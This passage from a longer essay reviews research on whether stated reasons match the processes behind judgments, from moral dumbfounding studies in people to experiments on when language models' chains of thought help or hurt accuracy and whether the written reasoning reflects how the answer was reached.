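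A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier suggests how people can leave out a step when they report how they solved a problem. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and people had to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even those who mentioned it remembered its effect, because others who were first shown a useless hint (a weight twirling on a cord) all credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

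Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, while those who described it as coming all at once did not. They suggest that the swinging cord may have been in short-term memory only briefly before the solution displaced it. If so, "It just dawned on me" honestly describes what the person remembers but leaves out the outside event that started the process a moment earlier.

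When people have practised a task, it is harder to tell whether they skipped a step or just didn't report it. In a study of paired words that Ericsson and Simon describe, most people said they had used linking words from earlier lists to learn new pairs. A group that practised the pairs for ten extra rounds reported fewer such links. The links may still have helped them without leaving a trace in memory, or practice may have made the links unnecessary. Ericsson and Simon compare an automatic skill to a compiled computer program, which runs much faster and no longer displays its intermediate results. They add that a compiled program also carries out fewer checks, which would mean that some steps are gone, but people's verbal reports would be the same whether the steps were gone or just not displayed.

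A person's inability to report any steps is therefore evidence for the argument from access, but only weak evidence for the argument from absence. It does count against the most ordinary kind of stepwise process, in which the person attends to each result, because people should usually be able to recall some of those results if asked immediately.

### When invented reasons are useful

Cushman describes cases in which there was no hidden reason for a person to discover. For example, an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous or wanting to avoid falling. Afterward, the infant might conclude that heights are dangerous and use this belief later. The belief is true, because the instinct evolved in response to a real danger, but it wasn't why the infant pulled back. The instinct may well be a process with several stages, such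 as detecting the depth and then triggering the movement, but none of them is a belief about heights that could have been the infant's reason.

Cushman thinks that much adult rationalization has the same function. Instincts, habits and social norms contain information that people haven't put into words, and people can extract some of it for later reasoning by asking what would have made an action sensible. Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction". For example, a cook might take a pan off the heat out of habit and then explain that the butter was about to burn. If the cook had no such thought, the explanation is false about the motive, but it may still be right about the butter, and an apprentice could learn from it.

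This works only if the actions were sensible. Someone who wants biscuits from the kitchen but wanders into the living room by mistake would gain nothing by deciding that the biscuits must be in there. Cushman replies that instincts and habits are adaptive on average, so learning from them is useful over time even though it sometimes misleads.

The evidence for this theory of why rationalization evolved is indirect. Altay and Mercier (2020) argue that the available data do not show that rationalizations improve people's reasoning or decisions. They think people rationalize to protect their reputations, and act on their stated reasons because others hold them to account. Thomas and Sarnecka point out that a rationalization can sometimes lead to better decisions by making a person's beliefs less accurate, so a useful rationalization is not necessarily true. Cushman's proposal also doesn't make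 the cook's explanation any more faithful, since what helped the apprentice was the information about butter.

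## Moral judgments that people cannot justify

Unlike the shoppers who easily explained their choice of stockings, people sometimes run out of reasons for a moral judgment but keep it anyway. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding, and some take it as evidence that the reasons people give for their moral judgments did not produce those judgments.

### Julie and Mark

In the best-known example, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, are travelling in France during their college holidays. One night they decide to have sex. Julie is taking birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. Was it OK for them to do this?

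Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, put this question to students at the University of Virginia. As McHugh (2018) notes in *It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!*, this influential study had a final sample of only 30 and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. A set of lecture notes, also called *Moral Dumbfounding*, quotes its method at length. There were five tasks:

- **Heinz:** should a man steal a drug to save his dying wife? The experimenters expected this dilemma to encourage reasoning.
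- **Incest:** the story of Julie and Mark.
- **Cannibal:** a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a body that someone had donated for research.
- **Roach:** would the student drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it?
- **Soul:** would the student accept two dollars to sign a paper selling their soul to the experimenter? A note on the paper said that it was not a binding contract.

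The experimenters wrote the incest and cannibal stories so that nobody came to harm, to rule out the usual reasons for condemning such acts. An interviewer then argued against whatever the student said. For the story of Julie and Mark, the interviewer mainly argued that the siblings had done no harm and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. After each task, the students rated their confusion, irritation and confidence, and how much they had relied on reasoning or on a gut feeling.

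At first 20% of the students said Julie and Mark's behaviour was OK. By the end 32% did, and the rest still condemned it. Students often said something like "It's just wrong" without giving a reason, or admitted they couldn't explain themselves. They did both least often with the Heinz dilemma.

### The social intuitionist model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, used dumbfounding to support a general theory, the social intuitionist model. According to this model, someone who hears about Julie and Mark quickly and automatically senses that they did wrong, and judges them directly from that intuition. The person usually reasons afterwards, to find support for the judgment. The model is "social" because it gives more weight to other people's influence than to private reasoning. Other people's arguments work by giving the listener a new intuition. Private reasoning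 can still override a weak intuition or bring up a competing one.

In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt inferred from dumbfounding that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". If so, a student who says "I can't explain it" is giving a more accurate report than one who cites the dangers of inbreeding. But a moral intuition, in Haidt's sense, is a judgment that appears without any awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion, so it may still involve steps that the person doesn't notice. Dumbfounding therefore bears on the argument from access much more than on the argument from absence.

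The Heinz results also limit what the study can show. *Why Is Moral Dumbfounding Significant?*, from the same lecture course, points out that the experimenters were comparing dilemmas. Since people were rarely at a loss over Heinz, the study shows at most that some moral judgments don't come from principles the person knows. The reasons people gave about Heinz may still not have been their real ones. Anyone can say that theft is wrong or that a life matters more than property, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to offer such familiar reasons whatever had caused their judgments.

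### The inference from failed reasons

The inference that people draw from the interviews has five parts:

1. A person gives a reason for a moral judgment.
2. An interviewer rebuts the reason, and the person gives it up.
3. The person keeps the judgment.
4. If the reason had produced the judgment, the judgment would not have survived without it.
5. So the reason did not produce the judgment.

People almost certainly keep their judgments when challenged. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, gave the Julie and Mark story to 110 people, of whom 87 rated the behaviour as wrong before reading a series of counter-arguments and 86 did so afterwards.

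Premise 4 is false as a general rule. In a 1980 experiment, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people invented cases suggesting that risk-takers make either good or bad firefighters. They then completely discredited the evidence, but people went on judging much as if the connection were real. A moral judgment could likewise outlast the reasons that produced it, especially if a person has held it since childhood and forgotten those reasons.

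A judgment can also rest on several grounds at once, as the verdict on the film review did. A person who objects to incest because of inbreeding, damage to the family and a rule against it will still object after hearing about the condom. The inference therefore works only if the interviewer has dealt with all of the person's reasons, including unstated ones.

### Whether people gave up their reasons

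Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people had never accepted the story's assurances. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students gave an average of 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 to the claim that the sex would leave the relationship unharmed and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings and those close to them.

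Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, using a procedure like the original one. The 21 who condemned the siblings could pick from a list of five reasons, all about harm, and add their own. The interviewer went through the precautions in the story and declared it "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody changed their judgment, but the average number of reasons they picked from the list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Either before or after this counter-argument, 15 of the 21 chose an option saying that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong.

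These students looked dumbfounded. But when the interviewer asked, all 21 said they could not believe that the siblings' actions would have no bad consequences, even though they had stopped citing harm. When the interviewer pointed this out, most explained that they had felt under pressure or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

This is strong evidence against premise 2. The students' final statements in the interview did not accurately reflect the reasons they still had, because of the conversation rather than a lack of access to those reasons. This also suggests a problem for any study that challenges a rationale and treats it as an admission when the speaker backs down.

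Royzman and colleagues gave 53 students a series of surveys over six weeks to find out how many people really lacked a reason. They counted a student as having a reason if the student doubted that the siblings had escaped harm, or held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when it harms nobody. Only 14 students had neither reason. Of these, 4 (29%) had said the behaviour was not OK, compared with 32 of the other 39 (82%).

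The researchers interviewed those four. One withdrew her judgment, another gave up the view that only harm matters, and a third said he had only been describing what society thinks. That left one dumbfounded person out of 53. Disgust predicted condemnation on its own, but not after the researchers controlled for whether students believed the relationship would survive unharmed.

We would expect the difference between 29% and 82% if beliefs about harm and norms produced the judgment. We would also see it if condemning the siblings led students to expect harm, and the students gave their judgments four weeks before they answered the questions about belief. Royzman and colleagues accept that some people may infer harm from wrongness, but reply that such people still sincerely hold a reason, so they aren't dumbfounded. That is a fair answer to the claim that people have no reasons, but a rationale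 that cites a reason adopted after the judgment would still be wrong about what produced the judgment.

### Having a reason and judging because of it

McHugh and colleagues illustrate this distinction with two friends. John suggests a swim, and Pat declines because changing and drying off would be too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat heartily agrees. Pat now endorses the crowd as a reason not to go, but had already decided not to because of the effort.

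They thought Royzman and colleagues had excluded people like Pat from the count of dumbfounded participants. In their own study of 110 people, they therefore asked for reasons in an open question straight after the story, before the counter-arguments and the questions about whether people could believe that nobody was harmed. But people may already have been thinking about harm, because before the story they had to say whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when it harms nobody. Later, the researchers asked how there could be anything wrong with what Julie and Mark did, since it harmed nobody. People could answer that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Twenty people (18%) chose the last answer.

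When McHugh and colleagues excluded everyone who endorsed a reason about harm or norms, as Royzman and colleagues had done, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they excluded only those who had both endorsed such a reason and mentioned it in their own words, 52 remained and 8 of them (15%) were dumbfounded. Twelve of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the behaviour had also endorsed a reason for condemning it, so endorsing a reason is weak evidence that it controls a person's judgment.

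The stricter test has the opposite weakness. A person may condemn the siblings thinking that harm will follow, but be unable to say so and only recognise the reason when a question mentions it. McHugh and colleagues would count this person as lacking the reason. Because the looser test counts any reason a person recognises and the stricter test excludes any reason they fail to state, neither can distinguish Pat from someone who had the reason but could not express it.

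To address this, a second study in the same paper checked whether people apply the principle about harm consistently in other situations. Few people articulated the principle, endorsed it and applied it consistently, and the researchers again found evidence of dumbfounding. This is a better test, because a principle that guides someone's judgments should affect more than one of them. But people often apply their own principles inconsistently, so some who failed the test may still have judged Julie and Mark by expected harm.

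How common dumbfounding appears to be depends heavily on what researchers count. In an earlier paper, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, proposed two measurable signs, which were admitting to having no reason and making an unsupported declaration. In interviews about four scenarios, they found the first in 17% of cases and the second in 9%. The following table compares the rates:

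| Study | What counted as dumbfounded | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Björklund and colleagues | Still condemning the siblings at the end | 68% |
| Royzman and colleagues, interviews | Choosing "no strong reason, just feels wrong" | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2017 interviews | Admitting to having no reason | 17% |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2017 computer tasks | Choosing an admission of having no reason | 16% and 20% |
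| McHugh and colleagues, 2020 | The same, among people who had not both endorsed and stated a reason | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| Royzman and colleagues, surveys | Condemning the siblings with no belief in harm or norms, and not backing down | 1 of 53 (2%) |

The 68% figure is a poor estimate because it includes everyone who kept the judgment, whether or not they were at a loss for reasons. The figures between 15% and 20% are more credible estimates of how often people say they have no reason, but they don't measure how often people actually have none.

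The effect extends beyond Western students. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found dumbfounding in samples of 165 people from China, 181 from India and 264 mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The cannibal story most often left people dumbfounded in the Chinese sample. In the other two samples, it was a dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. The man dies in that dilemma, so people can have trouble explaining why an act is wrong even when it causes harm.

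Some evidence also suggests that judging and explaining make different demands on the mind. In 2008, Haidt and Björklund mentioned an unreported experiment in which a distracting task made students more dumbfounded but left their judgments unchanged. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, likewise found that such a task can make people less likely to give reasons. These results would make sense if the judgment is intuitive and putting a rationale into words takes working memory. The evidence isn't strong, though. In a thesis, McHugh describes seven experiments, some with distracting tasks, that tried to explain dumbfounding by manipulating it, and judges their support for the explanations to be weak.

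### Reasons that the interviewer did not rebut

Most people would say that a drunk driver who gets home safely still did something wrong, because the driving was dangerous. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that people may condemn Julie and Mark for the same reason. The siblings couldn't know beforehand that everything would turn out well, so people can still object to the risk after being told that no harm occurred.

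In the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, the reason that students chose most often (12 of 21) was that the act could have harmed the siblings emotionally. Most of those who had cited possible harm dropped this reason after the interviewer said that no harm had occurred, even though the act could still have caused harm. So some students who seemed to have run out of reasons had given up a good one.

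Stanley and colleagues tested whether moral judgments follow perceived risk. In their first experiment, 238 people rated how likely it was that harm could have resulted and how wrong the behaviour was. The researchers made Julie and Mark first cousins in this version to get a wider spread of answers. The two ratings correlated at 0.64 for the cousin story and 0.42 for the cannibal story. In two further experiments covering six stories, the correlations were between 0.54 and 0.63.

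Disgust was more closely related to condemnation than risk was in five of the six stories, with a correlation of 0.80 for the cousins. People who are disgusted may also overestimate the risk. To test whether considering harm affects condemnation, the researchers had 636 people read either three ways the behaviour could have led to harm or three irrelevant ways the story could have gone differently, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Reading about possible harm raised the average wrongness rating on a 7-point scale from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the cannibal story.

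Those small effects show that risk can influence the judgment, but not that it influenced people who hadn't just read a list of dangers. Stanley and colleagues make a similar complaint about the dumbfounding studies, which never manipulated people's emotions and so could not show that disgust had caused the judgments.

People may also have been judging character rather than the act. Uhlmann and Zhu found that when someone did something harmless but offensive, people were less often dumbfounded when justifying a judgment about that person's character than when justifying a judgment about the act. A student who thinks Julie and Mark are reckless may say that what they did was wrong, and then struggle to defend a claim that is slightly different from what the student thinks.

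### Three principles and how often people can state them

All these studies have to guess what produced the judgment. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser took a more direct approach. They wrote pairs of stories that differed in one morally relevant respect, so that they could see whether the difference affected people's judgments, and then asked people to justify judging the two stories differently. They tested three principles:

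- **Action:** harm that someone causes by acting is worse than harm they cause by failing to act.
- **Intention:** harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than harm they foresee as a side effect.
- **Contact:** harm that involves physical contact with the victim is worse than harm without it.

The intention principle is the least obvious. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track where a man is standing. In one version, the man's body stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy object behind him stops it, and he dies only because he is in the way. Both versions save five people and kill one, but in the first, the man's death is part of the plan. Philosophers discuss this distinction under the doctrine of double effect.

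All three principles affected people's judgments, but people could justify some of the resulting patterns far more often than others. The researchers counted a justification as sufficient if it named a real difference between the stories that could account for the different judgments. About 80% of justifications met this standard for the action principle, about 60% for the contact principle, and about a third for the intention principle.

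*Our multi system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes people's inability to give a rational basis for strong convictions as a central motivation for intuitionist theories. The 2006 results suggest that people can state the principles behind some moral judgments but not others. A person who says "he pushed the man, and the other one just let it happen" may well be naming what mattered to them. The same person may be unable to explain a judgment that depends on intention, even though intention affected it just as reliably.

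The high rate for the action principle is not conclusive evidence of access. People had to explain why they had judged two stories differently, and they could easily notice that one character acts and the other doesn't. An outside observer could have given the same explanation by comparing the stories, as observers did in Nisbett and Bellows's study of the job applicant. The contact principle provides somewhat better evidence, because people often named physical contact as the difference while doubting that it should matter morally. Someone who only wanted a respectable justification would have had little reason to mention it.

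## When writing out the steps helps, does nothing or does harm

Asking people to defend a moral judgment rarely changed it. On some other tasks, putting their reasoning into words changes the answers people and language models give, and occasionally makes them worse. Accuracy with and without written steps is easy to measure, so there are many such results, but they are only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

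If a model gets more questions right with a chain of thought than without one, the text must have helped. The reasoning it states may not be what helped, since Greenblatt's models also improved when the extra text was just the numbers from 1 to 300. If accuracy doesn't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because accuracy would be the same whether the chain described how the forward pass reached the answer, solved the problem again from scratch or was made up to fit the answer.

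### Arithmetic, logic and everything else

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 with a total of 1,218 comparisons between chains of thought and direct answers. Chains of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because writing a chain uses more computation, and a fair comparison would let the direct method use as much.

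They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Writing out the steps raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems much like the bakery one. It brought little or no gain on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, seemed to be an exception, because chains of thought did improve the overall score. Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. As much as 95% of the gain came from the group with an equals sign, and direct answers were about as accurate on the rest. The gain therefore came mostly from questions that involved some calculation. Because the split depends partly on what the model wrote, it can't be used to predict when a chain will help.

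To see what the text contributes, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. For the bakery problem, the plan would be a short program with lines like `good = rolls - 18`. After writing the program, the model either answers at once, works through the program line by line in text, or hands it to a computer to run. On mathematics and logic, models usually had to work through the plan as well as write it to get most of the gain, and running the program on a computer was more accurate still in most cases. So the text seems to help mainly by holding intermediate results, like the 168 rolls and the 150 good ones.

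The film review involves no such calculation. Neither does a commonsense question that Sprague and colleagues quote, which asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (presumably a waterfall). Someone could write several sentences of reasoning about either, but there is no agreed procedure to follow and no number to keep track of.

Outside mathematics and logic, writing out the steps produced only small gains, and not on every task. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 13 datasets about knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, and found a statistically significant gain in about a third of the model-dataset pairs. Nearly half of the significant gains were on MMLU and its harder successor, where mathematics questions account for most of the improvement. Ten models also improved on StrategyQA, whose questions are designed to be split into steps.

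But a question can require several steps and still show no gain from writing them out. Chains of thought didn't improve the overall score on MuSiQue, whose questions explicitly combine several facts. The models may have combined the facts inside a forward pass, as Claude did with Dallas and Texas, or they may have lacked a fact that writing couldn't supply. A gain of zero is therefore poor evidence for the argument from absence, which holds only if there were no steps at all.

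### Letter strings, faces and licence plates

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks where a chain of thought makes models perform worse. They adapted six tasks from psychology studies, which had found that people do worse on them when they think in words.

One comes from research that Arthur Reber began in the late 1960s. People study strings of letters without knowing that a set of rules, called an artificial grammar, produced them. In a very simple invented grammar, each string might start with V, continue with any number of Ts and end with X, so VTTX would be grammatical and VTXT would not. People then judge whether new strings follow the rules. According to *Concurrent visual sequence learning*, they usually do better than chance but can't state the rules. *Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment in which people were right 65% of the time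 when they said they were literally guessing, though the statistics suggest a sample of only ten.

Researchers dispute what this ability consists of. Perruchet and Pacton argue that people may consciously know fragments of the grammar, such as pairs of letters that often go together. If so, a person who says "the two Ts looked right" could be giving a factor-faithful rationale without being able to state any rule. Liu and colleagues report that some studies have found that looking for rules makes people perform worse, while others have not.

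For the models, the experimenters generated 100 grammars and 44 test strings for each, or 4,400 problems. The model saw 15 grammatical strings and then classified a new one. Half of the new strings were grammatical, and the experimenters made the other half by changing one letter in a grammatical string. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly but only 64.4% after a chain of thought. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the other models also did worse after a chain of thought, as the table shows for the four that took both this test and the face test described below.

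| Model | Grammar, direct | Grammar, after a chain | Faces, direct | Faces, after a chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |

The paper's largest figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two different models. GPT-4o answered 94.0% of a subset of 440 grammar problems correctly without a chain of thought, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 57.7% of the same problems correctly. Liu and colleagues couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so we don't know how it would have scored without reasoning. However, GPT-4o scored 62.5% with a chain of thought, which they compare with the same 94.0%. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from writing out the steps and not from the change of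 model.

The face test is based on verbal overshadowing, the finding that describing a face can make it harder to recognise. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a lineup than those who had listed US states and their capitals. The *Registered Replication Report* (2014), which pooled results from many laboratories, confirmed the effect but found that it depended on timing. People who described the robber straight after the video were 4% less likely to pick him out than the control group, and people who did so 20 minutes later were 16% less likely. In all these experiments the robber was in the lineup, so people who described him may have remembered him just as well but become more reluctant to choose anyone.

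Liu and colleagues gave models a picture of a face and asked which of five other pictures showed the same person. The 500 problems used computer-generated faces, and all the faces within a problem matched in race, gender, age group, eye colour, and the length, colour and type of their hair. All six models did worse after a chain of thought, although for one of them the difference could easily be due to chance. Two scored below the 20% expected from guessing even without a chain of thought.

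The design makes the most obvious descriptions useless for telling the faces apart. "A middle-aged woman with short brown hair" fits all five candidates, so a model that picks the right face and gives this description as its reason has not explained why it chose that face over the others. Describing the shape of the nose might work better, but many of the differences people use to tell faces apart are hard to put into words.

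In the remaining task where chains consistently hurt performance, models had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to. One feature predicted the group correctly for eight of the ten, three features were irrelevant, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. The model guessed each vehicle's group, found out whether it was right, and repeated the list until it completed a round without mistakes or reached 15 rounds. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote a chain before each guess. The average rose from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus.

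With a chain of thought, GPT-4o levelled off at about eight correct answers out of ten, which is what a solver gets by following the rule and ignoring the exceptions. The correct labels for all ten vehicles were in the conversation throughout. People who have to explain their classifications make a similar mistake, because explaining encourages them to look for a general rule. When the experimenters strongly instructed the models to match licence plates, the harm disappeared. So the harm came from models writing about the wrong thing when they didn't have that instruction, not from writing itself.

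### Where the comparison with people failed

On the other three tasks, chains of thought had mixed effects or none:

- **Spotting a contradiction:** people get worse at seeing that two statements are inconsistent if they first have to explain how both could be true. GPT-4o went from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of these problems when it wrote a chain, although Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Liu and colleagues point out that the people had no training in logic, whereas models have seen a great deal of it.
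- **Tilting cups:** people judge better how far a cup can tilt before the water reaches the rim if they imagine the movement than if they reason in words. Models scored between 31% and 42% on a version with four options, and writing made no significant difference. They probably have no sense of movement for the words to interfere with.
- **Choosing an apartment:** people saw 48 statements about four apartments for a few seconds each, and chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating. Most models did better with a chain of thought. They could look back at every statement, and wrote out something close to a sum of the advantages and disadvantages.

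Liu and colleagues' explanations are plausible, but the last one is meant to explain a difference that may not exist. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes a later experiment on such choices with almost 400 participants. About 60% chose the best option whether they had deliberated or been distracted. If deliberation doesn't hurt people on this kind of task, there was no human effect for the models to reproduce.

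Liu and colleagues tested whether human failures are a useful guide by comparing their 50 results with random samples from 378 comparisons by Sprague and colleagues. None of 100,000 samples had as large an average drop. This test somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and models tend to rise or fall together on the same task. Human failures were a correct guide on three of the six tasks, which is still much better than random picking would be likely to achieve.

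### Newer models with thinking on and off

The models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. Many newer models let the user switch a thinking mode on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without thinking on easy questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a metre, and on hard puzzles and competition mathematics. Thinking helped slightly on the easy questions, although the paper describes it as wasted effort there. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 97.4% to 99.3%, and Qwen3-8B from 95.9% to 98.1%, after an average of 1,588 tokens of thinking. On the hard problems, Sonnet went from 32.1% to 58.3% and Qwen from 14.0% to 47.7%.

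The contrast between easy and hard questions is partly a result of how Aggarwal and colleagues selected them. They kept an easy question only if another model answered it correctly eight times out of eight, and kept a type of hard puzzle only if a small model with thinking beat a large one without it by more than 10 points. With thinking switched off, both models still wrote more than 2,200 tokens on average on the hard problems, so they were presumably doing some of the working in their replies rather than answering directly. The benefit of writing out the steps on these problems may therefore be larger than the figures suggest.

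Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. They used three tests. HiToM asks about beliefs nested up to four deep (what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks), ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. These are the scores for two models that can run with or without thinking:

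| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Among OpenAI and DeepSeek models, too, reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning models on ToMATO and better on ToMBench. So thinking doesn't consistently help or hurt on social questions.

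The most dramatic results are on HiToM, where OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation makes models fail at complex social reasoning. But they limited most models' output to 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so many of these responses may have hit the limit before the model reached an answer. When the researchers instead stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. They read this as a benefit of moderate reasoning, but a model that is made to answer will also do better than one that runs out of tokens before answering.

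In their question-by-question comparison on the most deeply nested HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. The totals differ by just 10, but thinking changed whether the answer was right on 88 questions, so the two modes must have worked differently on those.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests common sense with 100 questions that people should find trivial. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. Thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 77.3% to 80.3% and GPT-5.4's from 70.7% to 74.0%. The effect seemed to vary widely by category. GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 points on questions about social intentions and lost 26.7 on questions about everyday physics. Tang suggests that thinking sometimes leads the models to abandon a correct first answer.

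That may happen, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Each category has only five questions. Tang reports 10 runs per question but 300 responses per model, which would mean 3 runs. A change of 26.7 points is possible with 15 responses per category but not with 50, so the loss on physics probably amounts to four answers out of 15. The overall gain of about 3 points fits what Sprague and colleagues found for commonsense questions two years earlier, although Tang's models are far more capable.

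Accuracy also depends on how much a model writes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises as the reasoning gets longer, then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. We would expect this if more tasks become intuitive as models improve.

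### What a harmful chain can describe

A drop in accuracy after writing out the steps reveals more about the process than no change does. GPT-4o's accuracy on the grammar task fell by 23.1 points, so it classified at least about 1,000 of the 4,400 strings correctly when answering directly and incorrectly after a chain of thought. If the chain had only put into words what the forward pass was already doing, the answers should have stayed the same. On those strings, the written reasoning led the model to its answer by a different process, so it can't describe the process that produced the direct answer.

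A loss of accuracy doesn't always mean this. One model did badly on the apartment task because it often failed to give any answer after deliberating, and a response that hits a length limit counts as wrong whatever it says. The inference holds only when the model finishes its chain and gives a different answer.

It also applies directly only to steps written before the answer. If GPT-4o classifies a string at once and then explains itself, the explanation can't make the classification worse. But if the explanation uses the same sort of argument that GPT-4o writes when it reasons first, it would not easily account for the model's accuracy, because GPT-4o was right 64.4% of the time with such arguments and 87.5% without them. The model might explain itself differently after the fact, and an experimenter would have to compare the two kinds of text to find out.

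A chain of thought that lowers accuracy can still be a true account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose GPT-4o writes that a vehicle belongs to a group because of a feature that predicts the group correctly for eight vehicles out of ten, and then gets an exception wrong. The rationale may be entirely faithful, since the model followed the rule it wrote down. But it doesn't explain how the same model learns all ten labels in about three rounds when it answers without writing out any steps.

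Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found something similar in people. In their first study, 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about their choice of university subject. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams correlated with those of trained experts at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who had. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose.

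The MIT Press Reader raises doubts about the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have confused or forgotten some of the tastes. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five is too few to show much. Expert opinion is also a questionable standard for what someone ought to enjoy.

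The students' reasons matched the ratings they gave afterward. Those who wrote that they liked a jam for its fruitiness tended to rate it highly. Some may just have wanted to look consistent, but if Wilson and Schooler are right, many were correctly reporting what their rating was based on. Their reasons would still be wrong as an explanation of the preference they would have had if nobody had asked them to explain it.

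## Whether the answer is settled before the steps are written

The argument from timing depends on an intuitive answer being settled before the solver writes the rationale. GPT-4o's judgments about letter strings are a counterexample. Writing a chain of thought first turned many of its correct direct answers into wrong ones, so those answers were available but not settled.

More often, the chain doesn't change the answer. Either it could not have changed the answer, or it could have but happened to lead to the same one. To find out which, researchers cut chains short, insert errors into them, or try to predict the answer from the model's internal state before the model states it.

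### Cutting the chain short

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice datasets. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer based on what was left. If a four-sentence chain leads to the same answer after its first sentence as after its last, the other three sentences probably made no difference to the answer.

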